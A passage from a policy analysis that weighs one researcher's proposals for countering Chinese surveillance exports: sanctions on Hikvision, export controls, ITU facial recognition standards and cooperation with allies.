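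Her objection is fair, though the rule may matter less to Northlight than to the pension fund. When one investor sells old shares to another, the company receives nothing, so an investment ban hurts it mainly when it wants to issue new shares. In December 2021, the Treasury blacklisted SenseTime just before its stock market debut. SenseTime postponed the sale, excluded American investors, and still raised about $740 million before the end of the month. Peterson and Hoffman also noticed a loophole, since the ban named a SenseTime subsidiary and not the parent company.

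### Freezing out Hikvision

In May 2022 news outlets reported that the Biden administration was considering Global Magnitsky sanctions on Hikvision. Peterson urged the administration to impose them in an opinion piece for The National Interest. She wrote that in 2017 alone Hikvision had won five projects in Xinjiang worth $293 million, with terms running as late as 2040, and that evidence had since emerged that its cameras were used inside the internment camps. The United States had already imposed these sanctions on Xinjiang officials and police bodies. She considered those earlier sanctions largely symbolic, because the officials may rarely have travelled to the United States or done business there, and the camps stayed open. Hikvision had more to lose because it earned 27 per cent of its revenue abroad.

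She wanted allies to impose the same sanctions, as the EU, Canada and Britain had done with the Xinjiang officials in March 2021. She also wanted Washington to warn other companies that offered Uyghur detection, including Alibaba, Dahua, Huawei and SenseTime, that they could be sanctioned next. Otherwise one of them might take over Hikvision's work.

Jon Bateman, a technology policy analyst, had argued the opposite a few weeks earlier in the Carnegie Endowment's *U.S. Sanctions on Hikvision Would Dangerously Escalate China Tech Tensions* (2022). No global Chinese technology brand was on the SDN List, and he thought being added to it might destroy Hikvision. He expected that Beijing would feel pressure to respond, perhaps by freezing the Chinese assets of a large American company, and that Congress would then demand more sanctions. Foreign companies, unsure where the sanctions would stop,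 might start cutting ties with American technology in advance. He also found it hard to imagine that sanctions on one company would change China's policy in Xinjiang.

Bateman called Hikvision's human rights record arguably the worst of any globally recognisable Chinese technology company, and he agreed with Peterson that pressure works better when many countries apply it together. They disagreed most about threatening to sanction other companies. Peterson wanted to make that threat openly, as a deterrent, while Bateman thought carrying it out would amount to economic war on a growing part of the Chinese technology industry.

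Without naming Bateman, Peterson responded to "some experts" who found the sanctions too heavy-handed and wanted to save them for a more active conflict. She accepted that relations with China would worsen and that replacing Hikvision equipment around the world would be difficult. But she wrote that earlier measures had achieved no meaningful progress in Xinjiang and that the United States could not stand by while people there continued to suffer.

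This is a good reason to try something stronger, but it does not answer Bateman's doubt that these sanctions would help. If Hikvision earned 27 per cent of its revenue abroad, the other 73 per cent came from China, where the police pay in yuan. The sanctions could ruin Northlight's business in Brazil while leaving its cameras in Kashgar running. They make more sense as a punishment and as a warning to companies that hope to expand abroad than as a way to close the camps.

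Bateman preferred narrower export controls on products that need regular support from the supplier, such as business software, because an American company that cannot take back a chip from Xinjiang can still stop updating a program there. He expected even these controls to do more to limit American complicity than to change Chinese policy.

The Treasury appears never to have put Hikvision on the SDN List. In March 2023 BIS took the milder step of adding five Hikvision subsidiaries to the Entity List over their work in Xinjiang.

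### Surveillance chips and AI chips

Sarah Kreps was wary of export controls in general. She told the Brookings panel that making a chip takes about 500 steps in many places, so controls meant to slow China down could also hurt American companies. She thought that China was developing the technology anyway and that companies were getting around most of the controls. She preferred an alliance of friendly countries that would divide production among themselves. Peterson agreed that there were loopholes, but saw them as a reason to find out how well the listings worked rather than abandon them. Ishan Sharma doubted that naming companies was useful or sustainable, and suggested research into technical firewalls that could limit what customers do with surveillance products.

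A month after the panel, in October 2022, BIS introduced much broader controls on advanced AI chips. It cited human rights abuses, but its main concerns were China's military and supercomputers. Peterson published her surveillance proposals before these controls and argued for them on different grounds.

The Entity List restricts buyers for what they have done, and BIS can remove a company that changes its conduct. The AI chip controls are based on how powerful a chip is, so they apply to a Chinese hospital as well as to Northlight. They may also not cover surveillance cameras, because they are aimed at processors for large data centres and a camera can recognise faces with a much weaker chip.

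The US has since loosened its AI chip controls. In 2025 it let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the rules. That December, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the more powerful H200, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the US government. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while opponents fear they will help China's military and its AI companies catch up. Neither side has said much about the Uyghurs. A supplier still needs a licence to sell any of these chips to a company on the Entity List, but the more of them there are in China, the easier it is for a listed company to get them from a reseller.

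The Entity List has also become part of trade negotiations with China. In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which would have made it harder for a company like Northlight to buy chips through a subsidiary. In November it suspended the change for a year as part of a trade truce.

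## How does she want the United States and its allies to offer an alternative abroad?

Export controls may slow Chinese surveillance companies, but they don't give a foreign mayor who wants to reduce crime an alternative to a Chinese company's offer. Peterson wants democracies to provide one. Her plan relies mainly on technical standards, with public money to help companies write them and diplomacy to win allies' support.

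### Who buys Chinese systems

In 2020 Peterson wrote that at least 80 countries had adopted Chinese surveillance platforms since 2008. The number comes from *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (Greitens 2020). Greitens's team searched company, government and media reports in four languages. They counted a country if it had a system, such as Huawei's "Safe City" product, that combined data from several sources and fed at least one command centre. Hikvision cameras alone did not qualify. A country with one such city counted the same as a country with fifty, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people live under these systems.

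Countries with high crime rates were more likely to buy Chinese surveillance systems, and so were countries that mattered strategically to China. A country's level of democracy made little difference. The buyers are often mayors, governors or police chiefs who need results before the next election, and Greitens thinks ready-made Chinese systems appeal to them partly because they are quick to install.

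Chinese financing also helps sell surveillance systems abroad. In 2018 the Philippines agreed to buy a 12,000-camera system that was supposed to cut crime by 15 per cent. A loan from a Chinese state bank was to cover about 94 per cent of the cost.

Feldstein's *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* counts AI surveillance from any supplier and finds that 52 of the 97 countries using it in 2022 were democracies. Richer governments tend to buy from several suppliers. Saudi Arabia, for example, hired Huawei for safe cities, bought facial recognition cameras from Japan's NEC and got internet interception technology from Britain's BAE.

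Cities that buy surveillance cameras don't always get the drop in crime they hoped for. Lahore installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, and crime in the surrounding province of Punjab stayed flat or rose over the next several years. Lahore is only one city in a large province, so this is weak evidence, but Greitens found almost no rigorous evidence either way. A mayor might be more interested in a good study showing that the cameras don't reduce crime than in an American warning about Xinjiang.

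### From a proposal to a purchase

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency that issues technical standards for communications technology. Governments and companies can propose a standard. If a study group accepts the topic, editors write a draft and members argue over it. Drafting and adoption usually take about two years, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*.

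The draft then takes one of two routes. On the faster one, the study group consents to the text and members have four weeks to comment in a "last call". If nobody raises a substantive problem, the draft becomes a standard. Otherwise it may get a second review or move to the slower route, according to the status codes in a notice from the ITU (2021). The slower route is for standards that affect policy or regulation. It includes a formal consultation with governments, and a single government can block approval at the final meeting. Most drafts take the faster route. In April 2021, the study group that handled video surveillance used the faster route for 24 texts and the slower route for one, according to its meeting summary from the ITU (2021).

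ITU standards are voluntary. The technology policy think tank ITIF argues in its *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023) that national laws and regulations are the main way to bring about change. But governments can copy a standard into their regulations, and world trade rules encourage them to use international standards when they write technical regulations. Cities can also copy a standard into a tender.

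Suppose a Brazilian city's tender follows the Chinese draft standard for facial recognition, which required systems to store race and skin colour. Northlight, the hypothetical camera maker, already records both for the police in Xinjiang. A Swedish competitor that leaves them out to protect privacy would have to redesign its product or lose the contract. A human rights lawyer says in the Financial Times' *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards* that African governments tend to go along with what China and the ITU propose because they lack the resources to write their own standards.

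### What happened to the Chinese draft

In 2022 Peterson and Hoffman wrote that Chinese companies had been the "lone proposers" of facial recognition standards at the ITU, and that countries across Africa, Asia and the Middle East had widely adopted these standards. They also objected that the standards went beyond engineering into policy by recommending uses for the technology, such as police checks in public spaces, attendance checks at work and searches for fugitives among the local population. Peterson had made the same criticism on her own in 2020.

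These claims come from a December 2019 Financial Times report that drew on leaked documents. According to Greitens's account of the report, only Chinese companies had made submissions on surveillance technology since 2016, and the ITU had approved half of them. That supports the "lone proposers" claim. The claim about adoption goes further than the reporting. The Financial Times wrote that developing countries commonly adopt ITU standards in general, and the facial recognition draft was still unfinished.

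The ITU never finished the face recognition draft. China Telecom proposed the work in 2017, in ITU's *F.FRSReqs* (2017). In 2020 the study group considered a request to take the draft off the faster route, in ITU's *F.FRAVSReqs* (2020), and confirmed the move that June. In April 2021, 19 European countries and the EU proposed dropping the draft, in ITU's *F.FRAVSReqs* (2021). The group agreed to stop work that month, according to the ITU's entry for the draft, *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017). The entry gives no reason.

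This draft was therefore already off the fast track when Peterson wrote in October 2020 that the Chinese standards would be fast-tracked. Work on it had ended 14 months before she and Hoffman described such standards as widely adopted. She still called China's ITU standards fast-tracked at the Brookings panel in September 2022. The ITU's secrecy may partly explain this, since the public can see who sponsored the European proposal but can't read it.

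Other surveillance standards did pass. In 2019 the study group completed texts on ITU requirements for big data and cloud computing in visual surveillance. ITU's *Requirements for edge computing in video surveillance* (2021) covers processing data close to the camera. The draft *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems* was still under study in the period that began in 2025. Systems built to these standards could presumably run facial recognition as well, so Peterson was right to worry about the ITU even though her main example had failed.

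Peterson and Hoffman also wrote that democracies had yet to propose viable alternatives. That may be true of the ITU, but other bodies had been working on standards. ISO's *Use of biometrics in video surveillance systems*, from 2019, covers camera placement and how to compile a watchlist of faces. The ITU offers its standards for free, while ISO usually sells them, which may matter to a poor government.

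### Better standards, and who pays for them

In 2020, Peterson recommended that American representatives to the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative on responsible AI founded that year, draft competing standards with its technical experts and propose them at the ITU. In 2022, she and Hoffman recommended that the State Department lead this work, with GPAI as one source of experts. Neither brief explains what the standards should contain. An obvious start would be to leave out race and skin colour, require a record of every search an officer makes, and require the deletion of faces that match nobody.

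Those are all technical features, so a standard could require them without recommending any uses. Forbidding searches of peaceful protesters in a standard would be harder, because that is a policy decision, and a democracy that did so would be doing what Peterson criticised the Chinese companies for.

She and Hoffman also want the United States and its partners to subsidise companies that help write standards. They cite a 2020 Washington Post article's estimate that each engineer's work and travel cost $300,000 a year. At that rate, sending three engineers for the two years it takes to finish a standard would cost $1.8 million. A small company that makes face-blurring software probably can't afford this, though Huawei easily can.

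Their other evidence is weaker. When NIST asked industry about Chinese influence on standards, 12 of the 15 industry groups that replied wanted both government subsidies for companies' participation and a tax credit for standards work. Industry's support for subsidies does not show that the resulting standards would protect anyone's rights, and the brief attaches no conditions to the subsidies. *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law* raises a related concern about companies' influence over public standards, which subsidies would increase.

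The United States has since tried something similar on a small scale. In 2024 NIST awarded $15 million to ASTM International, a standards organisation, for a centre to support American work on standards for new technologies. The whole award would pay for 50 engineers for one year at the Washington Post's rate.

Peterson and Hoffman also want civil society groups to take part in standards development, to push for more openness and for civil liberties protections in the standards. At Brookings, Peterson called standards development "very much a closed-door process". The campaign group Article 19 has complained that human rights experts are absent from ITU meetings, according to Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses*. But if many companies can't afford $300,000 a year, most campaign groups certainly can't, and the brief proposes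 subsidies only for companies. In 2020 Peterson asked Congress to support organisations that counter authoritarian uses of technology, which could include paying for them to take part.

The brief also recommends that these groups discuss police use of AI with local communities and then press for policies that match public opinion. They should also investigate abuses and exports, name the companies responsible, and warn local leaders about data leaks and dependence on a single supplier. These warnings fit Greitens's findings because local leaders are often the buyers, and they may care about being unable to change suppliers even if they don't care about Xinjiang.

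### Talks with allies

In 2020 Peterson wanted the State Department's Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights and Labor to hold "Track 1.5" dialogues, in which officials speak unofficially with outside experts. Lawyers, engineers, businesses and campaigners from Europe and Asia would compare their countries' laws and identify the surveillance technologies those laws did not cover and the companies doing the most harm. She suggested South Korea, Taiwan and New Zealand as possible models for surveillance during epidemics.

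Diplomats would raise the findings in formal "Track 1" talks between governments, in GPAI, and in the Inter-Parliamentary Alliance on China, a network of legislators. She also wanted the bureau to encourage other countries to have their companies sign the Safe Face Pledge, a voluntary promise not to abuse facial analysis. The pledge's organisers retired it in early 2021.

In 2022, she and Hoffman also proposed using the US-EU Trade and Technology Council to help coordinate export rules. They wanted the Quad (the United States, Australia, India and Japan) to cooperate on research and production so that democracies build their principles into the technology.

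India's own policing complicates the second idea. According to Feldstein, Indian police use facial recognition to track down protesters and in sweeps that often target poor neighbourhoods with many Muslims and migrants. A system that India helped design might depend less on China but be no less repressive. The Quad's members would first have to agree on which police searches are unacceptable, and they could easily fail to do so.

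### Would a better standard change the purchase?

A standard doesn't provide financing for a buyer like the Philippines or reduce its crime. If a Chinese bank offers to pay for nearly the whole system, a privacy-friendly rival without a loan will probably lose, however good its standard is. Greitens therefore recommends talking less about China and more about what the United States can offer each buyer. She also wants American foreign assistance to help weaker democracies write legal safeguards.

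Standards could matter more to a city that has money and several bids. If its tender requires search records and automatic deletion, Northlight has to add them or drop out, so the city gets a safer product even if Northlight wins. But officials can switch off a safeguard or ignore the records, and only a law or a court can do much about that. In Saudi Arabia, a dissident would still have no one to complain to if NEC replaced Huawei.

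The European intervention at the ITU suggests a cheaper approach. The 20 sponsors, which did not include the United States, did not need a rival standard or a subsidy to oppose China Telecom's draft. The draft failed, though their opposition may not have been the only reason. Blocking a bad standard leaves buyers without a good one, so it works better as a first step than as a replacement for Peterson's plan.

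### Selling American AI instead

Since 2025 Washington has put more effort into winning market share for American AI. In July of that year, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to export complete packages of American AI, from chips to models and applications, with federal loans and guarantees available. Supporters expect countries that build on American technology to depend less on China.

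The order addresses the financing problem, which Peterson's standards do not. But it does not appear to add a human rights test to the existing export rules, and an American package could help a police force track dissidents just as a Chinese one could. Peterson wanted an alternative that would change how people under surveillance are treated, which changing the supplier does not guarantee.

In its AI Action Plan, also from July 2025, the administration agrees with Peterson that Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and it directs the State and Commerce Departments to counter authoritarian influence in standards bodies. It also criticises "burdensome regulations" from international organisations, a description that could easily include European privacy rules of the kind Peterson admired. She does not appear to have commented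 publicly on the plan or the export programme.

Several of the institutions she relied on have changed since she wrote.

| Institution | Her proposal | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| GPAI | Help draft competing standards (alone in 2020, with Hoffman in 2022) | Joined forces with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in July 2024 and kept its name |
| State Department human rights bureau | Host the dialogues (alone) | Lost much of its staff in the department's 2025 reorganisation |
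| Trade and Technology Council | Coordinate export rules with the EU (with Hoffman) | Appears not to have met since April 2024 |
| The Quad | Cooperate on research and production (with Hoffman) | Foreign ministers met twice in 2025 and started an initiative on critical minerals |

GPAI's experts could still draft a standard, but the bureau is poorly placed to organise the talks. An ally could host them instead, and the EU would be a natural choice after what happened in 2021.

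The United States has stayed in the ITU. In January 2026 Trump ordered it to leave 66 other international organisations, and the Associated Press reported that the administration wanted to focus on UN standards bodies where it competes with China, including the ITU. One of the 66 was the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online. CSIS's *Promote and Build*, a 2020 think tank brief that also called for a democratic alternative to digital authoritarianism, had urged Washington to support the coalition.
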